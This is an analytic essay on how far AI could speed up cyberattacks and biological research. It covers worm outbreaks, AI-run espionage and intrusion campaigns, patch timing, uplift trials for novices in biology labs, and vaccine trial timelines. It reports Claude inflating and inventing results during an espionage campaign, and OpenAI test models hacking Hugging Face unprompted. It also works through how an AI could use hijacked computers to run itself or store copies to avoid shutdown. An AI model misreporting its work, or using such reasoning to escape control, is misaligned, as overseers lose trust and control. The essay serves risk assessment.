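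Conficker's makers soon lost control of most of the machines they had infected, when a coalition of companies and researchers blocked their communication with them. Small errors in March 2009 twice let the makers back into part of the network, which they used to sell fake antivirus software to close to a million people. After that, the machines mostly sat idle. Nearly a million were still infected after six years, and in the median country the number fell by only 37 percent a year. Asghari and colleagues warn that other attackers can also get into such machines, so a cleverer intruder might have taken over the ones Conficker's makers lost. But defenders can sometimes clean machines remotely. In 2011, the FBI obtained court permission to delete another hostile program, Coreflood, from victims' computers, and reduced the number of infections worldwide by 75 percent.

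WannaCry locked people out of their files and demanded a ransom. It disrupted at least 80 NHS trusts and led to the cancellation of an estimated 19,000 appointments, but no NHS organisation paid the ransom. The defenders were partly lucky, because a more careful attacker would not have left a kill switch in the program.

NotPetya mostly destroyed data. It forced the shipping company Maersk to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs, which took ten days, according to ITPro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack*. Maersk put its costs at up to $300 million (Fortune, 2018), and the White House estimated the worldwide damage at $10 billion. Britain and the United States blamed Russia, which denied it.

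Whoever made NotPetya did enormous damage without keeping control of the computers they infected. An AI that wanted to cause a catastrophe could do the same, but one that wanted to use the computers would have to keep them running and keep their owners out. Maersk's recovery may also be a poor guide to recovery from a much larger attack, because Maersk could buy new equipment from suppliers that still had power and working phones.

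### Attacks in which AI did most of the work

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's model, Claude, to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says only a handful of the attempts succeeded. If that means five, the success rate was about one in six.

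Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from looking for weaknesses to using them. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. If the group's staff did only 10 to 20 percent of the work, they could run five to ten times as many attacks.

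The percentage is Anthropic's own estimate, and PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* noted that security critics were sceptical. The group relied mostly on hacking tools that anyone can download, so the campaign is better evidence that AI saves labour than that it out-thinks human experts. Claude also exaggerated its findings and occasionally made them up, for instance by claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work, so people had to check its results.

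Anthropic eventually detected the campaign from Claude's sustained activity, which it could see because Claude ran on its service. Over the next ten days, it closed the accounts and warned victims. Anthropic would have seen none of this activity if the group had run an open-weight model on its own computers.

A system that Google described in November 2026 needed less human help. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) reports that, after a person set it up, the system ran without human direction. It watched for new patches to popular web software, worked out which flaws they repaired, and attacked sites that still had those flaws. The operator seemed most interested in French websites in media, entertainment and education. Two months earlier, Google had said it had never seen fully autonomous attacks on real targets.

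Riley gives no success rate, but some of the attacks had evidently worked, because stolen data was on the same server as the system. The system was discovered because someone had mistakenly left that server exposed to the internet, and a more careful operator might have stayed hidden. All evidence of this kind is limited to attacks that somebody detected, and the attackers who got caught may be clumsier than the rest.

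Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that the way of working Anthropic described in November 2025 has spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state spies to lone criminals. In one case, criminals broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another, the intruders started with one stolen login key and had full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Google's investigators found that one attacker's agents had compromised thousands of login details in under six hours, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*.

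None of the attackers in Anthropic's hacking cases used its most capable models, which have stronger safeguards. They did serious harm with models well short of the best, much as the worms did with old flaws. Attackers might need a smarter model to break into well-defended targets, but these attackers had plenty of easier targets.

In the cases described so far, a person chose the kind of target. But in July 2026, two OpenAI models that the company was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without human direction and reached data in its live systems, as Alspach (2026) reports in *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack*.

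### Patching against the clock

A patch protects a computer only once somebody installs it. Until then, it can help attackers by showing them where the flaw is. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* says that the time between a flaw's announcement and the first attacks fell from weeks to days in the second half of 2025.

It has since become shorter in some cases. In August 2026, attackers exploited two flaws in PaperCut, a program that manages office printers. Security researchers used AI models to produce working exploits within a day of the flaws becoming public. Four days after the announcement, according to Riley, a separate campaign that probably also used AI hit hundreds of organisations. In at least one of them, the intruders controlled the network within minutes.

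How much this speed matters depends on how fast people install patches. About eleven weeks after the patch against Conficker was released, a third of computers still lacked it. If the same share of unpatched machines received the patch each week, the number still unpatched halved every seven weeks. The table compares these owners with hypothetical careful owners who patch half of their remaining machines every three days.

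| Time from patch to attack | Still exposed if half are patched every seven weeks | Still exposed if half are patched every three days |
|---|---|---|
| Three weeks | 74% | 1% |
| Four days | 94% | 40% |
| One day | 99% | 79% |

Faster attacks mainly hurt careful owners, who used to be almost completely safe by the time an attack came. They make little difference to owners who are slow to secure their systems, most of whom were already exposed to slower attacks.

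AI could help defenders write and test patches sooner, but intelligence alone doesn't get them installed. A hospital can't restart the computers in an operating theatre during surgery, and it may need the manufacturer's approval before changing a scanner's software. Many devices now update themselves, so the Conficker figures probably overstate the delay for an ordinary laptop today, though they may understate it for a forgotten old router.

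### Whether cheap discovery helps attackers or defenders

For several years, the Linux kernel's developers fixed about 500 vulnerabilities in each new version. The number rose to about 1,000 in version 7.0 and has since risen to between 1,500 and nearly 2,000, according to TechSpot (2026). AI found most of the recent ones. The developers used to receive two or three reports a week and now get five to ten a day. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the private mailing list for these reports "almost entirely unmanageable".

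The rise is less alarming than it sounds, because most of the flaws are minor or affect obsolete parts of the kernel. Developers have also removed some old parts, which got rid of dozens of flaws.

Attackers have good reason to expect to gain in the short run. They can turn a patch into an exploit within a day, while many owners take weeks to install it. They can also adapt to defences faster. Anthropic describes a Russian spying group whose agents checked whether security products could recognise its tools and rebuilt any that were recognised. Defenders used to slow such groups down by learning to recognise their tools, but Anthropic says that AI has "inverted the cost back onto defenders". It adds that attackers can stay ahead of detection by doing this "at least in theory". Attackers also don't care if their software breaks something, but a defender's faulty patch may crash customers'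 computers.

Defenders' best short-term advantage is that they can often search for flaws first. A software maker can run the newest model on its code before releasing it, and AI companies can give defenders early access to a model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Defenders also sometimes catch an exploit before it does harm. Google found an exploit for a previously unknown flaw. It believes attackers had built the exploit with AI and planned to use it widely, and it may have stopped them in time. The autonomous systems that attackers use now also leave many traces, which makes them easier to detect, but more capable systems might learn to leave fewer.

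Over a longer period, making flaws easier to find should help defenders more than attackers, because a software maker who repairs a flaw removes it from every copy that gets the update. But defenders could spend years fixing flaws before break-ins became much rarer. Suppose a program has 1,000 serious flaws, and an attacker who needs only one of them has a 10 percent chance of finding each. If the maker fixes 900, the attacker is still almost certain to find one of the other 100. If the maker fixes 990, the attacker's chance of finding one is 65 percent. It falls to 10 percent only if the maker fixes 999.

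This assumes that both sides search equally well and that the maker adds no new flaws. An attacker with a better model might find flaws that the maker's model missed, as the successive searches of Linux suggest. Companies also keep writing new software. Even perfect software would not stop an intruder with a stolen password. Anthropic thinks the greater danger from AI comes from faster and cheaper work at every stage of an attack, rather than from large numbers of new exploits.

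Attackers will most likely gain for some years, and defenders will then recover their position on maintained software. A developer whose model was much better than everyone else's could still break into well-maintained systems for as long as its lead lasted. Neglected computers will probably stay easy to seize, as the ones Conficker infected were, so it matters how much an AI could do with them.

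### What seized computers are worth

Many people fear that an AI could copy itself onto millions of hacked computers and become impossible to shut down, or use their computing power to become smarter. In most of the countries that Asghari and colleagues studied, about 80 percent of the machines infected with the Conficker worm in 2010 were on the networks of consumer internet providers. An intruder who seized computers on a similar scale today would probably also get mostly home machines.

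Suppose an AI seized 200,000 home computers, about as many as WannaCry infected. The table compares them with one data-centre rack, a cabinet holding 72 AI chips. The figures are round assumptions. Each home computer has 8 gigabytes (GB) of spare memory and no gaming graphics card, and the rack is typical of high-end equipment from around 2025.

| | 200,000 home computers | One rack of 72 AI chips |
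|---|---|---|
| Memory in total | 1,600,000 GB | 14,000 GB |
| Arithmetic steps per second in total | 2 × 10^17 | 1.8 × 10^17 |
| Data each machine or chip can send per second | 0.0025 GB | 900 GB |

The home computers have over 100 times as much memory as the rack and about the same arithmetic speed, but each sends data 360,000 times more slowly. Gaming computers might be 50 times faster at arithmetic, but their internet connections would be no better.

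The slow connections matter because a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence, is too big to run on one home computer. If the model takes up 1,000 GB, the AI would have to divide it among 125 home computers, each doing its part of the calculation and passing the result to the next. If each result is 32 kilobytes, sending it takes about 13 milliseconds, and the trip across the internet might take another 30. With 124 handovers, the model would need more than five seconds to produce one token. A 1,000-token answer, roughly a page and a half of text, would take about an hour and a half.

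A data centre producing 50 tokens a second with the same model would be over 250 times faster than the home computers. GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours for a typical run on AISI's hardest range. If it spent all that time producing tokens, the same attack would take more than five months on the home computers, and by then the owners might have replaced the machines or changed the passwords.

Home computers also get switched off. If each had a 1 percent chance of dropping out in any hour, a chain of 125 would have a 28 percent chance of running for an hour without interruption. The AI could keep spares ready, but each spare would need its own copy of part of the model.

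The network would do better at work that isn't urgent. The 200,000 computers could form 1,600 chains, each working on many separate questions at once, so the total output could be large even though each answer would be slow. That might suit an AI reading through large amounts of stolen email, but it would be of little use to one trying to out-think a security team during an attack.

Training a new frontier model would be much harder. Karnofsky assumed that training the first human-level system would require about 10^30 steps of arithmetic, which would take the 200,000 computers about 160,000 years. A run a thousand times smaller would still take them 160 years, or a little over three years on ten million machines, about as many as Conficker infected.

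Even these times assume that no computer waits for another. In ordinary training, the computers exchange corrections after every step, and sending 8 GB would take nearly an hour on a home connection, compared with about a hundredth of a second in the rack. Researchers can reduce the delay by exchanging corrections less often, but the computers still do arithmetic at the same speed.

Many other uses need little communication between machines. An intruder can steal passwords and bank details from each computer separately, or wipe all the computers, as NotPetya did. In 2009, Cutwail, a network of 1.5 to 2 million hijacked computers, sent an estimated 74 billion spam messages a day, nearly half of the world's total. Seized computers could also store copies of an AI's files, so that it could start again later if it found somewhere to run.

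A small AI model can run entirely on one home computer, which avoids the slow connections between machines. With 8 GB to spare, each machine could run a model with several billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), good enough to write convincing scam emails or sort stolen files. How capable a model can fit into 8 GB is the part of the calculation most likely to change. If developers found a way to fit the ability of today's frontier models into that space, each of 200,000 hijacked home computers could run a model that capable.

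An AI that needed a lot of computing power would do better to take it from a data centre. Criminals already try to do this. Cybersecurity Dive reports that hackers are taking over companies' cloud systems and targeting their AI models, and SecurityBrief US describes an intruder in a hijacked cloud account who asked for more graphics hardware to run AI. But whoever pays for that hardware is likely to notice when the bill rises or their own work slows down. The owner can then close the account or shut down the machines, which is much easier than cleaning up ten million home computers. Stealing access to an AI service has the same weakness. In one of Anthropic's cases, a criminal used a victim's stolen key to an AI service for further attacks and had access for about three weeks.

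## Laboratory experiments with AI in biology

A biologist whose cells die has to grow new ones, which can take days or weeks, whereas an intruder who loses a hijacked account can try another the same evening.

Biologists often describe their work as a cycle of four steps: design, build, test and learn. Suppose a company wants a laundry enzyme that works in cold water. Its scientists decide how to change an existing enzyme (design). They order DNA that encodes the new versions, put it into bacteria, and wait for the bacteria to grow and make the enzymes (build). They wash stained cloth with each version and measure how much of the stain is left (test). Then they work out why some versions did better than others (learn), and start again.

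Designing and learning are mostly thinking, while building and testing are mostly handling materials and waiting. However intelligent the researcher is, bacteria in good conditions take about 20 minutes to divide, and human cells in a dish take about a day.

Suppose, for illustration, that each 16-day cycle takes two days to design, ten to build, three to test and one to learn from. An AI that thought instantly would still need 13 days per cycle to build and test. It would save far more time by needing fewer cycles. If people needed ten cycles and the AI needed four, the AI would finish in 52 days instead of 160.

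Biological tests are often slow and hard to learn from. Zitnik (2026) points out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that each test usually answers only part of the question, and that an AI has to allow for errors in the results.

### AlphaFold

Proteins carry out most of the functions of living cells. Each one starts as a chain and folds into a shape that largely determines what it can do. For decades, finding the shape of a single protein in the laboratory could take months or years. Some early stories about an AI takeover relied on a machine that could design new proteins. Critics replied that even a superintelligence might need an impossibly large computer to predict how they would fold. This objection had some theoretical support, because computer scientists had proved that folding is extremely hard to calculate in simplified models, at least in the worst case.

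In 2020, DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold won a contest to predict protein shapes that laboratories had measured but not yet published. Its median score was about 92 out of 100, and scientists regard a score of around 90 as comparable to a laboratory measurement. By 2022, DeepMind and its partners had released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, nearly all known proteins.

The critics were wrong about what computers could do, but AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 protein shapes that scientists had measured over roughly 50 years. Those measurements allowed it to save later researchers a great many experiments. An AI could not learn in the same way to predict how a whole human body responds to a new medicine, for example, unless somebody first collected the data.

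AlphaFold also left much of the problem unsolved. It mainly predicts one fixed shape for each protein, although many proteins change shape as they work. Later versions can predict how proteins fit together with DNA and with drug molecules. But even a perfect picture of a protein isn't enough to show everything it does in the cell, or whether blocking it would cure a disease.

### Designs that people built and tested

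A model that has learned how proteins fold can help design new ones. In 2025, the company Chai Discovery used its model Chai-2 to design up to 20 antibodies for each of 52 targets. Antibodies are proteins that the immune system uses to recognise invaders, and many modern medicines are antibodies. About 16 percent of the designs bound to their target, compared with roughly 0.1 percent for earlier computer methods. Going from design to laboratory result took less than two weeks.

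At a success rate of 0.1 percent, a laboratory has to build about a thousand designs for each one that works, compared with about six at 16 percent. The saving in time is proportionally smaller, because laboratories can screen very large numbers of antibodies at once.

The successes were also unevenly spread across targets. If every design had had the same 16 percent chance of working, a set of 20 would have contained at least one success about 97 percent of the time, but Chai-2 found a working antibody for only half of its targets. Its success rate must have varied by target, and where it was low, another 20 designs from the same model might not have helped. An antibody that binds to its target also needs much more work before it can become a medicine.

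Researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used AI to design whole phages, which are viruses that infect only bacteria. *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, by King, Driscoll and colleagues, describes how they used models that had learned from DNA much as a chatbot learns from text, with a small, well-studied natural phage as the template. According to the scientific information service CAS, the team made nearly 300 of the designs and recovered 16 working phages, or about one for every 18 designs.

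A mixture of the new phages killed bacteria that had evolved resistance to the template phage, while a comparable mixture of natural phages did not.

This work depended on people, who chose the template, sorted through the candidates, and made and tested the designs. Asimov Press' *AI-Designed Phages* points out that one of the models, though trained on millions of phage genomes, couldn't necessarily design a working phage on its own. When researchers earlier used it to write the genome of a small bacterium, the result lacked critical parts and probably would not have functioned. The template phage has only 11 genes, while the common gut bacterium it infects has more than 4,000.

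Longer genomes should be much harder to design. CAS says that as genomes get longer, the number of designs a laboratory must build and screen rises far faster than the cost of computing. As a crude illustration, suppose a genome twice as long were like two of these phages joined together, and both halves had to work. If one design in 18 works for each half, only about one in 324 would work for the whole. A better model would improve these odds, but nobody knows by how much.

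An AI can also make discoveries by searching existing data. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents, with only general direction from its scientists, had searched DNA records and found a new system of enzymes in phages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) reports that people did all the laboratory work and that nobody yet knows what the enzymes are for. A biologist in Copenhagen says his team had already been studying them for four years. Finding out what the enzymes do will probably take experiments.

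### Laboratories run by a language model

Robots can do some of the building and testing. OpenAI says that in much of the life sciences "the bottleneck is iteration", meaning the number of times researchers can repeat the cycle. Its post *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes an attempt to remove that bottleneck by connecting GPT-5 to an automated laboratory at Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company.

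The task was to make a protein more cheaply in a mixture of ingredients taken from cells, rather than in living cells. GPT-5 proposed mixtures, robots made them and measured how much protein each produced, and GPT-5 used the results to plan the next round. The robots tested about 36,000 mixtures over six months, according to R&D World. There were only six rounds, according to *GPT-5 Reduces Cell-Free Protein Synthesis Costs by 40%*, so each covered about 6,000 mixtures and took a month on average.

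By the end, the protein cost $422 per gram, 40 percent less than the previous best. Each litre of the mixture also yielded 27 percent more protein, according to the project's scientific paper, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*.

These are real gains, but the project is weak evidence about how much intelligence speeds up biology. The 40 percent figure compares GPT-5's result with earlier published work, not with the results of human scientists who had the same robots for six months, or of an ordinary search program. With 6,000 tests per round, a much less intelligent planner might also have found a good mixture.

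The task was also unusually suitable for robots. There were no cells to keep alive, and the protein glows green, so a machine can estimate how much there is from the brightness. Such reactions usually take hours rather than weeks, so most of each month must have gone on other work, presumably including preparing materials and setting up each round. According to gu-log's blog post *GPT-5 Becomes a Lab Scientist* (2026), people still had to carry the ingredients and load the sample plates. Better robots could probably shorten the month a good deal, but they couldn't do the same for an experiment that has to wait for an animal to grow.

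Newer models can attempt more of the work. Before releasing GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, OpenAI had a company test it in a simulated laboratory, on a project that would take several weeks in a real one. According to OpenAI's description, quoted in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026), the model had to design the experiment, operate the instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the data, with no help once it had started. OpenAI says it has not yet decided what result would be worrying. A simulation is also easier than a real laboratory in one respect, because it contains only the problems its programmers thought of.

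### Choosing the next experiment

An AI can reduce the number of cycles only if it chooses good experiments. Luuk's model represents this skill with β, the chance of picking the best idea to test. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) tried to measure it in *LabBench*, using 20 decisions from the records of real laboratories in drug discovery and genomics. They gave AI agents everything the scientists had known at the time and asked them what to do next. They then marked each answer against 20 to 22 criteria based on what the laboratory had decided.

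GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did best, each meeting about 41 percent of the criteria. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. Their responses to a one-sentence hint showed that they already had the necessary knowledge but had apparently failed to see which piece of it mattered.

The scores may make the agents look worse than they are. Reilly and colleagues reworked tasks that an AI had solved too easily, which lowers scores by design. They also treated the laboratory's decision as correct, so an agent that thought of a better experiment than the scientists did would have lost marks. A test like this could hardly show that a model is better than the experts. Still, agents that chose well would probably have agreed with experienced scientists more often than these did.

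The two best agents scored almost the same, although GPT-6 Astra took five minutes on a typical task and Opus 5.5 took 35. The 30-minute difference hardly matters if the next step is a two-week experiment.

### Novices at the bench

Most people who might want to make something dangerous have never worked in a laboratory. Researchers therefore try to measure uplift, which is how much more people can do with an AI model's help than similar people can do without it.

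*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest hands-on trial, held in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five routine tasks, including measuring tiny amounts of liquid, keeping human cells alive, joining pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus of a kind used in gene therapy. They received safety training but no instruction in the techniques. The models' biological safeguards were switched off.

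Only four people with language models (5.2 percent) and five without them (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks. With so few successes, the results are consistent with anything from the models cutting the success rate by three-quarters to raising it 2.6-fold. Hong and colleagues calculate that even if the models had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting the effect.

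The participants' partial progress is more informative. In the group with models, 69 percent grew cells successfully, compared with 55 percent of those without, and they did so about six days sooner. More of them reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that a language model makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a range from 0.74 (a lower chance of success) to 2.62.

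The researchers also tested participants' nonverbal reasoning. Among those with only the internet, people who scored higher were more likely to grow cells successfully. The relationship was about as strong among those with language models, though less certain. Participants' own intelligence therefore seems to have helped at least a little, and access to a model did not obviously make up for a lack of it.

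A smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory points in the same direction as the partial results. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues asked ten employees who had never worked in a wet lab to make harmless bacteria produce a protein, a task that takes about three days. On their first attempt, three of the five with OpenAI's o1 model succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. If the model made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in its favour about a quarter of the time.

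In an early version of the Los Alamos study, people using a different model repeatedly got instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. Someone who knew the machine would have ignored the instruction, but a novice might have spent a while looking for the button.

### Written tests and the missing uplift

The same generation of models looked far more capable on written tests. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3, one of the models available in the Massachusetts trial, did better than 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties. In UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, experts scored 44 percent on questions about what had gone wrong in biology experiments, and the best models scored a little over 80 percent.

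Models also helped novices a great deal with written work. UK AISI asked people without a scientific background to write a plan for a laboratory procedure, and *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) had novices answer biology questions and do related work on a computer. The table compares these results with the hands-on ones. A value of 1 means the model made no difference.

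| Study | Task | Effect of having a model | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Writing a workable laboratory plan | Odds 4.7 times as high | 2.8 to 7.9 |
| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* | Biology questions and computer tasks | 4.16 times as accurate | 2.63 to 6.87 |
| Hong and colleagues | A typical laboratory task | 1.42 times as likely to succeed | 0.74 to 2.62 |
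| Hong and colleagues | All three core laboratory tasks | 0.79 times as likely to succeed | 0.24 to 2.62 |

The first row gives odds, which make the difference look a little larger than it is when success is common. If 20 percent of people without a model wrote a workable plan, odds 4.7 times as high would mean that 54 percent of people with a model did, which is still a large improvement.

The gap probably exists because laboratory work takes manual skill. A novice can read that cells should look healthy without knowing what healthy cells look like. Both groups in the Massachusetts trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, presumably because videos show people what to do with their hands. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, still describes the need for this kind of practical knowledge as a significant barrier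 for people without training.

But lack of skill is only part of the explanation. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks on behalf of the research groups SecureBio and RAND. They looked at the task of joining pieces of DNA, which begins with choosing the right pieces on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the model group as choosing correctly, of whom 12 went on to succeed, which made the lab work look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had asked for both right and wrong pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had a plan that could have worked. Since 12 of them succeeded, the success rate for the lab work was about 41 percent rather than 21 percent.

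The models had often given bad advice, and the novices couldn't tell. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions much better. If all 60 people who got as far as requesting materials had received a correct plan, and 41 percent of them had then succeeded, about 25 of the 77 would have completed the task instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who found a workable plan in 2025 may also have been better at the manual work.

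Many participants could have gotten more out of the models. Four in ten never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped the model identify what had gone wrong. In the study of written tasks, novices using models scored lower than the models did alone, so the novices sometimes failed to use correct answers the models had given them.

It is less clear whether more practice with the models would help. UK AISI says that in its own laboratory studies, novices who made more use of a model were more likely to succeed, but Hong and colleagues found no such pattern in the one task where they could check. Even in AISI's studies, the people who asked more questions may have succeeded because they were more determined.

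Motivation could matter too. The participants in Massachusetts were paid volunteers who could work on the tasks only during their sessions and couldn't ask another person for help. Someone with a strong reason to succeed might keep trying for a year or hire a technician. In other ways, the trial was easier than a real project would be. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and all the necessary materials, and they didn't have to combine the tasks into one project.

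According to METR, four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. Models have improved a great deal since, but as of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a comparable hands-on trial with 2026 models. The finding that models gave novices little practical help therefore applies to the models of mid-2025. The corrected advice that Rodriguez and colleagues describe is a good reason to expect a larger effect in the next trial, though I would be surprised if it were as large as the effect on written tests.

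### What the experiments imply about pathogens

AI would give someone a dangerous advantage in biology only if its designs were better than other people's, and the antibodies and phages make this more plausible than it was a few years ago. But people have tested AI designs mainly on narrow, measurable goals, such as whether a protein binds to its target. An attacker seeking a strategic advantage would need a design that worked as intended in human bodies and whole populations, where there is far less data to learn from and no quick way to test designs.

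AI companies' own assessments suggest that models are better at known biology than at inventing new threats. In its *System Card* (2026) for two models released in September, Anthropic judges that the less restricted one could meaningfully help somebody with basic technical training make a known weapon. It also judges, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed for a novel weapon. Two leading pandemic scientists whom OpenAI invited to question a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards reported that it "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or novel threats (quoted in Turner). SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found the model highly capable in biology but not a distinct step beyond earlier ones.

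These judgments describe current models, but a superintelligence would by definition outdo the rare experts. The two scientists also asked short, open-ended questions to imitate a beginner looking for ideas, so an expert might have got more out of the model.

An AI has no hands, so however intelligent it is, it would still need control over materials and over the robots or people doing the laboratory work. It could send instructions to a robot laboratory, as GPT-5 did, but Ginkgo owned the building, supplied the ingredients and could have stopped the robots at any time. It could also work through people, as the models did in the trials with novices. The novices knew what they were taking part in and wanted to succeed, but most still failed. None of the experiments tested whether an AI could recruit skilled workers without their realising what the work was for.

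The most important gap concerns experts. METR notes that the Massachusetts trial addressed only the danger of novices doing things they otherwise couldn't, and that trials with teams of experts would be much harder to run. Experts have the practical skill that the novices lacked, and they are more likely to notice when a model suggests the wrong piece of DNA or a button that doesn't exist. They may therefore gain more from the same advice. This is worrying if they work for a state weapons programme, but most work in universities, hospitals and drug companies, where they could use the same models to design treatments and vaccines.

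## How long vaccines and drugs take

Experts who design a vaccine with AI still have to test it on people. Vaccine design could be fast even before today's models. Chinese scientists published the genome of the coronavirus that causes COVID-19 on 11 January 2020, and by 13 January the biotechnology company Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health had settled on a vaccine design. US regulators authorized the vaccine eleven months later.

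### The COVID-19 vaccines

The table follows Moderna's vaccine from the genome to its US authorization. The last column is a rough judgment of how much time a much more intelligent team could have saved.

| Stage | Dates in 2020 | Days | Possible saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing the vaccine | 11 to 13 January | 2 | Almost none |
| Making a first batch, checking it and getting permission to test it | 13 January to 16 March | 63 | A few weeks |
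| Early trials of safety, dose and immune response | 16 March to 27 July | 133 | A month or two |
| Efficacy trial, up to the first result | 27 July to 16 November | 112 | A few weeks |
| Further safety data and review | 16 November to 18 December | 32 | A week or two |

Designing the vaccine took two of the 342 days, so instant design would have moved the authorization only from 18 December to 16 December. Design was that fast because years of earlier work on related coronaviruses had taught researchers how to hold the virus's spike protein in a useful shape. Greater intelligence would therefore have helped most before the pandemic.

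Moderna finished its first batch on 7 February and spent much of the next five weeks on checks and permissions, which better planning might have shortened. In the early trials, volunteers got two doses four weeks apart, and their immune systems then needed time to respond. A team that could predict the best dose might have skipped some comparisons between doses. In the efficacy trial, a better forecaster could have placed more trial sites where the virus was about to spread. US regulators also wanted at least two months of safety data after the second dose for half of the participants, a wait that greater intelligence could not have shortened.

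If these guesses are about right, the vaccine would have taken roughly eight months instead of eleven. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, says in *Machines of Loving Grace* that regulators approved the COVID vaccines in nine months and arguably should have needed about two. The nine-month figure is right if he counts from the first injection in March. But most of the saving he describes would have come from regulators accepting less evidence, which they could have done without AI.

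Making and delivering the doses took longer still. Governments had paid companies to manufacture vaccines before anyone knew whether they worked, so vaccination started within days of authorization. Even so, only a little over half of the world's people had received a dose by the end of 2021, and in the poorest countries fewer than one in ten had. Greater intelligence could have improved factories and delivery routes, but it would have done less about rich countries buying most of the early supply.

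### Waiting for infections

In an efficacy trial, researchers typically give some people the vaccine and others a dummy injection. They then wait until enough people have caught the disease to compare the two groups. The wait is roughly

months needed = infections needed / (people unvaccinated × monthly infection rate)

Suppose the researchers need 150 infections among 15,000 unvaccinated people, and 0.25 percent of them catch the disease each month. That makes 37.5 infections a month, so the trial takes four months. If the vaccine prevents 90 percent of infections, about 15 people in a vaccinated group of the same size will have caught the disease by then. These numbers are close to those in Moderna's trial, which had about 15,000 people in each group and planned its final analysis at 151 cases. Recruiting people and waiting for the vaccine to take effect add to the four months.

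The researchers' intelligence doesn't appear in the formula, but people can change the numbers that go into it.

| Change | Time needed | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 months | |
| Twice as many participants | 2 months | Whoever pays for the trial |
| Trial sites where 1 percent of people catch the disease each month | 1 month | The researchers, if they can predict where that will be |
| Deliberate infection of volunteers | Weeks | Ethics committees and regulators |
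| A blood test that regulators trust to predict protection | Weeks | Regulators, once earlier trials have shown that it works |

British researchers deliberately exposed volunteers to the coronavirus in 2021, after the first vaccines were in use. About half caught it. At that rate, exposing 300 unvaccinated volunteers would produce about 150 infections within a couple of weeks. But researchers choose young, healthy people for such trials, so the results may not hold for the elderly. Nobody would run such a trial with a virus that kills half of those it infects.

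Regulators already accept antibody levels instead of infection counts when companies update their flu vaccines. Researchers first had to show that the antibodies predict protection, so a substitute measure usually helps later vaccines against a disease more than the first. An AI might find a good substitute sooner by searching old trial data, but regulators would still have to trust that substitute.

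A more effective vaccine also needs a shorter trial. If the first 20 infections were all among the unvaccinated, that would be strong evidence that the vaccine works, since with equal groups an ineffective vaccine would produce that result about once in a million trials. At 37.5 infections a month, 20 take only 16 days. A superintelligent designer could therefore save time here, but little compared with the COVID vaccines, which were already highly effective. In Moderna's first result, 90 of the 95 cases were in the unvaccinated group.

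Researchers can learn quickly that a vaccine protects people and still know little about its rare side effects. If a vaccine seriously harmed one person in 10,000, a trial with 15,000 vaccinated people would probably include only one or two such cases, and the researchers might not be able to tell them from ordinary illness.

### A vaccine in 100 days

In 2021, the G7 countries backed a goal of having vaccines, tests and treatments ready within 100 days of recognizing a pandemic threat. In its *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026), the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat judges the target "not yet achievable in many areas". It expects AI to speed up the design of vaccines and drugs, but describes shrinking research budgets, too few candidates in the middle stages of testing, and emergency arrangements that few people have tried out.

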